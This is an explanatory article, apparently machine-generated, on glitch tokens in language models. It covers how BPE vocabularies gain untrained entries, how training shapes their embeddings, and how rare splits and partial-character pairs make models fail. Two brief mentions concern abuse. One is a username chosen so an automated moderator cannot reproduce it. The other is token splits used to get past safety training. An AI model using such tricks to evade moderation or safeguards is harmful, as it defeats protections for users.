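# Unexpected behaviour of learned systems on rare or unseen inputs, and how to test for it

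## Background: the discovery of glitch tokens and the kinds of rare input

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It can handle nearly everything people type and still behave strangely on an input that its training hardly covered. The best-studied examples are glitch tokens. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A glitch token is on that list, but the model fails to handle it in tasks as simple as repeating it.

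### The finding of 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (February 2023) that they had discovered glitch tokens by accident. They were studying the vectors, or lists of numbers, that OpenAI's GPT-2 and related models use to represent units of text. They sorted these vectors into clusters and looked up the unit nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. That unit should have been typical of its cluster, but the same few odd strings kept turning up in run after run: " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading spaces are part of the strings). In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, and in the smallest GPT-2, these strings' vectors lay close to the centre of the full set, perhaps because training had barely changed them from their starting values.

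Web searches explained nothing, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute".

They then screened all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They first asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to repeat each token, with prompts like "please repeat this string". They used pattern matching that ignored capitals and quotation marks to remove the tokens it had repeated, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to copy each list, and removed the ones it copied correctly. This left 374 tokens, about 0.7 percent of the vocabulary, that neither model had repeated correctly.

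Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 133 of the 374 tokens "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group are mostly the ends of familiar words. ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics"; it could easily write these fragments inside a word and failed only when it had to write them alone. The researchers acknowledged that the line between the two groups was a matter of judgement.

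The model failed on the weird tokens in several ways. Sometimes it gave an evasive reply, such as "I can't hear you." Sometimes it substituted another word, so that " guiIcon" came back as "idiosyncrasy", and "EStreamFrame" as "SpaceEngineers", itself a weird token. Occasionally it produced an insult, as when davinci-instruct-beta was asked to repeat "StreamerBot" and wrote "You're a jerk." For some tokens, the model gave different answers to the same request at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness and should give the same answer every time. It answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. ChatGPT responded to most of the weird tokens by writing an opening quotation mark and stopping.

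These examples don't show how often the models responded with insults. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) listed the twelve wordings of the request they had used and said they had picked the strange completions out of many thousands. They estimated a frequency only for one substitution, " newcom", which appeared in about 15 percent of the completions. It is a fragment of "newcomer" that the models otherwise repeat without trouble.

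OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the GPT-3 models did not change. That June, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read " davidjl", which may be part of a Reddit username, as "jndl" or "JDL".

Later models have the problem too. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) described how both models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and found that 12 to 20 percent of entries failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it, and counting its characters.

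### How a model reads and writes text

A program called the tokeniser first cuts a prompt into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. The vocabulary is a numbered list of every token the tokeniser can produce. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453. Present-day vocabularies are larger, and OpenAI's open-weight models have one of 201,088 tokens, according to the company's *gpt oss* documentation. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, using an automatic procedure run on text that may differ from the training text. This is how scraps of web-shop code and game logs got their own entries.

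How a tokenizer splits text can change a model's answer. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens, and "fortawesome", which it encodes as a single glitch token. The model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

The model itself never receives letters. For each token number it looks up a vector, the token's input embedding (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), and whatever the model can make of the token has to come through that vector. The model's layers then combine the vectors of all the tokens so far into one new vector, *h*, from which it predicts what comes next. To do so it compares *h* with another vector for every entry in the vocabulary, the output embedding *u*. The comparison gives a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into next-token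 probabilities:

$$P(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_t}}{\sum_s e^{h \cdot u_s}}$$

Here *t* is the candidate token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same vector to represent a token as input and to score it as output. GPT-J uses two separate vectors.

A program around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, though, tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that this had happened with the robot and the banana, but they did not test it.

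A model can therefore repeat a token only if the token's input embedding distinguishes it from all other tokens and its output embedding then receives the highest score. If either condition fails, the model outputs the wrong string.

All these vectors start as roughly random numbers, which training then adjusts. In each step, the training program runs the model on stretches of real text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and changes the model's numbers slightly to raise those probabilities. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. If a token never occurs in the text, the model gets no examples of how it is used.

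This long first pass produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular habit of answering questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and conversations, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and by rewarding the kind of answer they want. In use, a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) often precedes the conversation. The vocabulary usually stays the same throughout. For example, OpenAI used one tokeniser across all the training stages of gpt-oss, so an entry that the model didn't learn in the first pass stays in the vocabulary when the assistant goes into service.

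Post-training can change what a failure looks like, but base models, which have had no post-training, also fail on anomalous tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins showed this with three base models. Base models do not follow instructions, so the researchers gave each one three examples of copying a string, followed by the string to copy. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

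| Base model | Anomalous tokens copied (of 85) | English words copied (of 100) | Nonsense strings copied (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

To a human reader, the nonsense strings look at least as odd as " SolidGoldMagikarp", but a tokeniser splits a random string into short pieces that the model has seen many times, and copying familiar pieces in order is easy. The difficulty with an anomalous token is that it is a single unfamiliar unit. Size did not help in this test, since GPT-J, by far the largest of the three models, copied the fewest anomalous tokens.

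### Rare units, rare combinations and rare situations

A token that hardly appeared in training is a rare unit, and the standard example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". An input can also be rare even if all its tokens are common.

An input can be rare because it combines familiar units in an unfamiliar way. In July 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong described such a case in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. The message was "see the below" followed by a long dash on the next line. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released, often responded by writing the missing text itself, as though continuing the user's message. It produced invented questions, whole conversations and poor mathematical proofs. If the user then asked where this text came from, the model attributed it to the user's prompt. A second account, *What Claude Saw Below*, also describes answers to questions that nobody had asked. The effect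 did not appear consistently. One commenter on the forum got it about 70 percent of the time, while another failed in more than thirty attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through its programming interface. Tang and colleagues cite the case as evidence that glitch tokens persist, which seems a stretch, since neither the words nor the dash is unusual.

The other kind of rare input is ordinary text in an unusual situation. Three dashes in a row are common in documents, where they mark a break, but rare as the whole of a message to an assistant with no system prompt. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes sending that message in ten identical requests. The replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens and included short stories and technical specifications. Further runs kept the message the same and varied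 the system prompt. Without a system prompt, 7 to 10 replies out of 12 were documents of this sort. When the system prompt stated that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of the 24 replies were, and the model asked what the user had meant. With the shorter prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", 9 replies out of 12 were still documents.

The boundary between a combination and a situation is not sharp. "See the below" could count as either, since it also worked better under some settings than others. The distinction is still useful because it changes what a tester has to do.

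Units can all be tested because they come in a finite list. Rumbelow and Watkins could try all 50,257 entries in 2023, and Tang and colleagues ran three tasks on each of the 262,144 entries of Gemma 4. Combinations are too numerous to test in full. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 40 billion ordered pairs and 8 quadrillion triples, so a tester needs some signal to guide the search. There is no list of situations, so the tester has to write down which circumstances might matter (the system prompt, the position of the text, the settings of the model) and vary them while keeping the text fixed, running each case several times because the outputs vary so much. For example, someone who checked the three dashes only under a full production-style system prompt would have found nothing wrong.

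### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

Writers often use the same name for under-trained tokens and glitch tokens. An *under-trained token* was rare or absent in the model's training text. A *glitch token* is one that a model fails to handle in simple tasks, such as repeating it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) focus on under-trained tokens and reserve the stricter word "untrained" for tokens with clear signs that they never occurred in the training text. Tang and colleagues classify tokens purely by how a model behaves.

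Both properties depend on the model as well as the token. GPT-2 and GPT-J both have " SolidGoldMagikarp" in their vocabularies, but Land and Bartolo could confirm it as a problem only in GPT-J. They suspect that GPT-J's training text was less similar than GPT-2's to the text used to build the vocabulary.

Under-training is a common cause of glitches, but a model can also fail on a token that appeared constantly in its training. Many models receive a special token that marks the start of a text, which they read but never have to predict. In Jamba, a model from the company AI21, the vectors show that this marker was clearly present in training, yet the highest probability Land and Bartolo could get the model to give it was about one in a hundred million. The marker is therefore a glitch token by the repetition test, even though it isn't under-trained. "Bsite" may be a milder case, since a model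 can see a word-ending often but almost never see it alone.

A rare token may also pass the copying test in the historical definition, which doesn't specify how many times a model must see a token before it can copy it. GPT-2 XL copied half of the 85 suspect tokens in the 2023 experiment. Some of those it copied were probably rare in its training, although nobody can check without the training text. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that passed their repetition prompts but could still cause wrong behaviour in other tasks.

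Land and Bartolo typically find that 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary is severely under-trained, whereas 12 to 20 percent of the vocabulary consisted of glitch tokens in the ten models of 2026. Part of that difference comes from the harder tasks. Models are known to be bad at counting letters, and for 15 to 29 percent of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found in each model, the model failed only the counting task. But the repetition task alone still identifies 7 to 10 percent of the vocabulary as glitch tokens.

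Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how each test defines failure. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent even after prompts designed to make repetition easy, whereas Tang and colleagues fail any answer that is not an exact match. When Land and Bartolo applied their test to all 49,575 eligible tokens of one model, OLMo, 191 failed, or 0.4 percent. A model's general ability also affects the count. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens in the smaller and 15,878 in the larger, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain several thousand of the failures.

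## How a vocabulary comes to hold tokens the model never learned

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with the smallest units of text and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often. Because BPE chooses what to join only by frequency, a username that appears a hundred thousand times can get an entry as easily as a common word. The pieces that BPE joined to form the username also stay in the vocabulary.

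### BPE on a tiny corpus

Suppose a developer builds a vocabulary from a text of 21 words: the invented username "jozi" ten times, "the" seven times and "this" four times. The starting vocabulary is the eight letters that occur in the text. (Real tokenisers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, but a plain English letter is one byte.) The program splits the text at spaces, so that no token can span two words, and counts every pair of neighbouring letters.

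1. The pair t + h occurs 11 times, in "the" and "this". No other pair is as frequent, so "th" becomes a token.
2. Three pairs now tie at 10, namely j + o, o + z and z + i. The program takes the leftmost and adds "jo".
3. The pair jo + z occurs 10 times, which gives "joz".
4. The pair joz + i occurs 10 times, which gives "jozi". The username is now one token.
5. The pair th + e occurs 7 times, which gives "the".

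If the developer stops here, the vocabulary has 13 entries. GPT-2's developers went on for 50,000 merges.

The tokeniser cuts a new text by splitting it into letters and applying the same merges in the same order. "Jozi" passes through "jo" and "joz" and always ends up as a single token. The table shows how often each merged token appears in the finished output, first for the original 21 words and then for the same text without the username.

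| Token | Count when merged | Uses in the original text | Uses without the username |
|---|---|---|---|
| th | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| jo | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| joz | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| jozi | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A model trained on the original text would learn the token "jozi" but not "jo" or "joz", which never appear as separate tokens in that text. If the username were removed from the training text, the model would learn none of the three.

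Leftovers like "joz" are common in real vocabularies. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a score, which is its number of uses in finished text divided by those uses plus the uses of every longer token built from it. In the example, "th" scores 4/11 and "joz" scores 0/10. Useful pieces such as "re" also end up mostly inside longer tokens, so a low-scoring token counted as a leftover only if its neighbours were nearly always the same. On a large crawl of English web pages, between 4 and 10 percent of the English entries in six current vocabularies met both conditions, including " includ" and " tremend". The cut-offs differed between types of tokeniser, so the ranking of the six vocabularies means little.

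Most of these fragments do occur occasionally. GPT-2's vocabulary has " practition", which is used as a token 13 times in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings such as "practitionerr". The harm also seems to be small on average. Sun and colleagues added spelling mistakes to 10,000 quiz questions to make the tokeniser produce fragments. For example, they wrote "asssembly", which it cuts into "ass" and "sembly". Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points out of 100. Nearly half of that drop remained when they barred the fragments, so some of it came from the spelling mistakes.

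### One text for the tokeniser, another for the model

The username in the last column of the table is the more serious case, because there a complete and once-frequent string has no training at all. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, give a simple model of how such strings get in. A string *t* enters the vocabulary *V* if its frequency reaches a threshold θ, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. Separating out the contribution of one dataset *D* gives

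$$t \in V \iff f_{\text{rest}}(t) + f_D(t) \ge \theta$$

In the example, the threshold lies somewhere between 4 and 7. A common word clears it with or without *D*, but a rare string clears it only if a particular dataset repeats it often enough. If the developer then leaves that dataset out of the model's training, the model has no examples from which to learn the entry. Jain and colleagues call this an idealisation, since in real BPE each merge changes the counts for the next. They use it to infer from a finished vocabulary which datasets went into it.

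The most famous glitch tokens fit this account well. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "Smartstocks" and " davidjl" (from "davidjl123") are the usernames of people who posted on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Its most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. OpenAI probably included these comments, or a copy of the forum's leaderboard, in the text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary and filtered most of them out of the text used to train the model, though nobody outside the company can check this. The leaderboard also appears in code shared on GitHub, so the names may have come from there.

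The entries are numbered in the order of the merges, which gives a further clue. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. One would expect neighbouring numbers if "Fan" nearly always followed "TheNitrome" in the tokeniser's text, just as "jozi" came directly after "joz" in the example.

Other glitch tokens come from equally narrow sources. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code of online shops, and its leftover fragments "InstoreAndOnline" and "oreAndOnline" are also tokens. About ten glitch tokens match text in saved games of *Kerbal Space Program*. The Japanese word for "thirty-one", サーティワン, is probably a token because the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, which uses that name in Japan, once ran a promotion inside a mobile game.

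StarCoder2 is a code model whose developers published the tokeniser's training text, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to the exact documents they came from. Several long tokens of run-together Latin filler came from one document that shows how long a variable name can be in Java, a programming language. Several Swiss German tokens came from a single file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect. Because one document can be enough to add tokens to the vocabulary, Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any document can add to a pair's count.

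If the main cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model, models that borrow a tokeniser should have more under-trained tokens than models trained on the same dataset as their tokeniser. Land and Bartolo's results allow this comparison. They ran their repetition test on the 2 percent of each model's entries whose vectors looked most suspicious, and counted those that failed as confirmed under-trained tokens.

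| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's own | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-J | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | built on the model's own dataset | 10 | 993 |
| Pythia | same tokeniser and dataset as GPT-NeoX | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

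GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but only GPT-NeoX uses a tokeniser built on that dataset. GPT-J's vocabulary has 200 tokens the model never learned, and GPT-NeoX's has 10. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokeniser but was trained on different data, and it has 178.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments, and other differences between models can change the counts substantially. Two sizes of Google's Gemma share a vocabulary, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in the smaller and 800 in the larger. They also had to use a different measure to pick GPT-2's candidates, because its input and output embeddings are tied. The gap between Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL is therefore very weak evidence for the effect of the mismatch. The 18-fold and 20-fold gaps involving GPT-NeoX are much harder to explain without it. The few tokens that remain in GPT-NeoX, such as "FFIRMED" and " affidav",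 look like BPE leftovers, which a matching dataset cannot prevent.

### Spam phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024 and has used it for many models since. It contains more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of six experts labelled these tokens and classed 773 of them, or 46.6 percent, as polluted. The category includes harmless phrases such as "watch online", but gambling and pornography alone make up 41 percent. GPT-4's older vocabulary has no polluted tokens of this length.

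GPT-4o repeated 96 percent of the normal long tokens correctly but only 54 percent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated all of them. The failures therefore come from giving each phrase its own token, not from the phrases being hard to copy.

GPT-4o, however, may have seen these tokens in training. When Zhang and colleagues entered one spam phrase, the model tended to answer with others, which suggests it had learned that they occur together. They suspect that the phrases were in the first pass of training but not in the later stages. In a public web dataset, they found a Chinese news page with ordinary text in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where one gambling phrase appeared 67 times. A model could learn from a list like that which phrase follows which without learning what any of them means.

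OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, so anyone could inspect their token vectors. Training often shrinks the input vector of a token that never appears, so length is a rough sign of use. In gpt-oss, about 936 entries have very short vectors, with lengths of around 2, and nearly all of them are reserved entries or single bytes. Many of the spam phrases have vectors with lengths of about 200, not far below the longest English ones (" accordingly" has 247), which suggests that training changed them a great deal.

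Vector length is an imperfect proxy for exposure because it also depends on other factors, including the stage of training at which a token occurred and how the developer applied the shrinking. For example, the larger gpt-oss model was given 49 Chinese tokens with especially long vectors, four times each. It identified and translated 10 of them correctly every time, but never did so for 26. The correct translations are better evidence of exposure, because a model receives no characters and can know what a single-token phrase means only if it met that token in training. For the 26 tokens it never translated, the long vectors show at most that training changed those vectors. A firmer answer would need experiments that alter the vectors and measure the effect.

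The phrases that OpenAI's models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). Some repositories there contain spam, and others hold lists of banned phrases for content filters. The correlation is weak evidence of where the phrases came from, since a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common elsewhere too.

### Bytes, reserved entries and configuration errors

Some vocabulary entries would go unlearned even if the tokeniser's training data perfectly matched the model's. Nearly all text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that stores each character as one to four bytes. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokeniser that starts with all 256 has thirteen entries that valid text never uses. Land and Bartolo found that these bytes are among the most common untrained tokens. Some developers leave them out and include only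 the other 243.

A vocabulary can also leave out too many bytes. Some BPE programs start with only the bytes that occur in their own sample. *TokEval* (2026) describes three tokenisers that cannot represent certain bytes because they were built this way on English text alone. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks one byte that occurs in valid text, and its tokeniser replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

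BPE on bytes can also merge across character boundaries. For example, it can join the last byte of one Chinese character to the whole of the next, producing a token that is not readable text by itself. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that any byte-level vocabulary smaller than the full set of Unicode characters either cannot represent some text or permits token sequences that are not valid text.

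Developers deliberately leave other entries empty, reserving them for markers they may want later, so that they can add a new kind of message without changing the tokeniser. Jamba has 1,542 untrained entries of this sort. Models have learned some markers that should be untrained, probably because programming guides and code about language models contain them as ordinary text.

Configuration errors create unreachable tokens, which no text can produce. To find them, a tester turns each vocabulary entry into text, runs the tokeniser on it and checks whether the same entry comes back. In Cohere's Command R, more than 1,400 emojis that the developers had added by hand failed this check, and their vectors showed no sign of training. StableLM2's developers reused a vocabulary with entries for multi-digit numbers but set the tokeniser to split every number into digits, which made those entries unreachable.

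Some unreachable tokens did appear in training. OLMo has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which were in its training data. Land and Bartolo trace this partly to a later change in the tokeniser software. Users cannot trigger an unreachable token by typing, so the main drawback is wasted space in the vocabulary.

Small differences in how developers clean the tokenizer's text and the model's text can have the same effect as using different datasets. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained, perhaps because cleaning removed them from the model's text. The Yi model's vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", and a faulty processing step may have dropped the backslash and left the "n" attached to the next word.

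### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar sequences

A model can also fail when it has seen every token in the input many times. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines tokens that contain part of a character, and counts between 1,222 and 2,956 of them in each of five vocabularies. Such a token depends heavily on its neighbour, because the same stray byte can complete many unrelated characters. The researchers paired tokens that complete each other but come from different writing systems, so that the pair had almost certainly never occurred in training. To rule out under-training, they used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, as judged by the tokens' vectors.

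One such string is サーミ能. The tokeniser cuts it in the middle of the third character, so the first token ends with two of that character's bytes and the second begins with the remaining one. Jang and colleagues asked each model to repeat or explain up to 100 strings like this, using four different prompts, and counted a failure only if the model got the string wrong with all four. For comparison, they used pairs of complete tokens with about the same level of training. They then repeated the test with the original strings cut at character boundaries.

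| Model | Partial-character pairs | Complete-token pairs | Same strings, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the most informative because the text is identical and only the split into tokens differs. The tokeniser would never split the text this way, yet four of the five models did better with it, which suggests that the partial characters cause the failures. Command R did slightly worse, and the researchers could not explain why. People rarely type such mixtures by accident, but Jang and colleagues point out that someone could choose one as a username so that an automated moderator could not write it correctly.

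Splitting text in an unusual way does surprisingly little harm when the tokens themselves are ordinary. A tokeniser always splits " cat" the same way, but the vocabulary also allows a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly split the questions of 20 English benchmarks in this way and compared the scores with those from the usual splits. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B 73.1 percent. Splitting everything into single characters reduced these figures to 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. Some tasks became easier with a different split. Llama's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

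These models were all instruction-tuned. Base models did badly when Zheng and colleagues gave them text cut into single characters. At most 32 percent of the words in their replies were common English words. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear", which was evidently at least partly related to the question. The researchers think that both kinds of model treat the odd cuts as misspellings, and that a base model continues the text in the same style. Instruction tuning separates the user's message from the reply, so the model can answer in normal spelling. When the researchers varied the tuning procedure, they found that this separation was the important part.

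The result for English does not fully carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages on six tasks. Cutting the text into tokens at random lowered the average score by 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Llama's loss is about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, although the tasks were different. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already cuts them almost into single characters, so there was hardly any other way to cut them.

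Users normally have no control over how a tokeniser splits text. Ghosh and Jyothi note that the problem arises when developers change a tokeniser after training, for instance by removing entries or adapting it to a new language. They also note that attackers have used deliberately chosen splits to get past safety training in English.

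## What training does to tokens it rarely sees

A vocabulary entry that never occurs in the training text still has an input embedding and an output embedding. Training changes the output embedding at every step but barely changes the input embedding. Both facts follow from the formula for next-token probabilities, and they explain some of the odd geometry that Rumbelow and Watkins measured in 2023.

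### Output embeddings

At each position in the training text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If *t* is that token, *h* the model's final vector and *u* an output embedding, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -h \cdot u_t + \log \sum_s e^{h \cdot u_s}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a vector is the direction in which changing that vector raises the loss fastest. The program moves the vector the opposite way. For any token *i* other than the correct one, *u*<sub>i</sub> occurs only in the sum, and differentiating gives

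$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_i}}{\sum_s e^{h \cdot u_s}}\, h = p_i h$$

The correct token's gradient has an extra −*h* from the first term, so it is −(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)*h*. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies each gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result. The correct token moves towards *h*, and every other token moves away from *h* in proportion to its own probability. Here is one step with a vocabulary of four tokens and a learning rate of 0.1.

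| Token | Probability | Change in output embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" (correct) | 0.60 | +0.040 *h* |
| "the" | 0.30 | −0.030 *h* |
| absent token A | 0.06 | −0.006 *h* |
| absent token B | 0.04 | −0.004 *h* |

Tokens A and B never occur in the text, so they are never the right answer, and training only moves their vectors away from *h*. At each step, both vectors move along the same line, by amounts that differ only because the tokens' probabilities differ. Over a training run, the vectors drift in the same direction, and the remaining difference between them is mostly the random difference they started with.

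The pushes would cancel out if the final vectors pointed evenly in all directions. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that a single direction lowers an absent token's score in every context exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the final vectors. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Gao and colleagues argue that the origin almost always lies outside it in practice, because of how models rescale and shift their vectors. The loss then keeps falling as the absent token's vector moves further along that single direction, so the ideal vector is infinitely long.

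Training lowers the score of a token that never appears as the target, but no finite output vector can bring its probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to zero. Each update to the vector is proportional to *p*<sub>i</sub>, so the updates shrink as the score falls. If the hidden state *h* stayed constant, stochastic gradient descent would need about ten times as many steps for each further tenfold drop in probability.

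Most developers use a different method, Adam, which weakens this brake. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each number's recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares, and changes the number by

$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient *g* is steady, *m* is about *g* and the square root of *v* is about the size of *g*, so the fraction is close to 1 or −1 however small *g* is. With a learning rate of 0.0003, stochastic gradient descent would turn steady gradients of 0.001 and 0.000001 into steps of 0.0000003 and 0.0000000003. Adam turns both into steps of about 0.0003. The gradient of an absent token is small and fairly steady, since each training step averages over a large batch of text and the part of *h* that varies from place to place largely cancels. Adam therefore keeps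 moving such tokens long after their probabilities have become negligible.

In the table, the four changes add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that this holds for any vocabulary under stochastic gradient descent, so the average of all the output embeddings stays where it started. But under Adam, they found that *v* was roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets a learning rate about 100 times higher. The pushes on rare tokens then outweigh the pulls on common ones, and the whole set of vectors drifts. In a small GPT-2-style model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average vector ended up 82 percent as long as a typical individual vector, compared with 3 percent when all tokens were given the same *v*.

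### Input embeddings

A model looks up a token's input embedding only when the token is in the text. If the token never appears, the loss does not depend on that embedding, so the gradient is exactly zero, and Adam's rescaling, which can magnify a small gradient, leaves it at zero.

That leaves weight decay, a rule that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. In its usual form it multiplies an input embedding *x* by a factor just below 1, where λ is the strength of the decay:

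$$x \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps the vector has

$$0.99997^{100{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 percent of its starting length. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. If it falls smoothly to zero, its average is about half the starting value, and the vector keeps about 22 percent of its length. Its direction does not change at all, because decay shrinks every coordinate by the same proportion. Some developers exempt embeddings from decay, in which case the vector simply stays at its starting value, which Land and Bartolo note is typically small too.

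In a model with separate input and output embeddings, a token absent from the training data has a short, random input vector and an output vector much like those of other absent tokens.

### Tied embeddings

Some models use the same vector to read a token as input and to score it as a possible output. If the token never appears in the training data, the vector gets gradient updates only from its use in scoring outputs. These updates move the vectors of all absent tokens in the same direction, while weight decay shrinks the random differences between them. The tokens become harder for the model to tell apart, although their vectors may not be short.

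Output gradients also influence the shared vectors of ordinary tokens more than input gradients do. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied models with similar untied ones and found that the shared vectors resembled the untied models' output embeddings more than their input embeddings. Output gradients are larger than input gradients early in training. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the imbalance causes it.

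Tying saves memory and remains common in small and medium-sized models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the models that tie their embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that don't. Anyone inspecting a model's vectors needs to know whether its embeddings are tied, because the same vector length can mean opposite things. In an untied model with weight decay, a short input vector suggests that the token was rare, but in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's tied models, trained with ordinary Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors (the correlation between length and frequency was −0.66 in the small model described above).

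### A puzzle in the 2023 measurements

Rumbelow and Watkins found anomalous tokens near the centre in GPT-2 small and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the same tokens were among the farthest from the centre, and that model also copied the most of them.

| Model | Embeddings | Typical anomalous token's distance from the centre | Average token's distance | Anomalous tokens copied (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
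| GPT-2 small | tied | 1.53 | 3.39 | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 3.33 | 1.84 | 43 |
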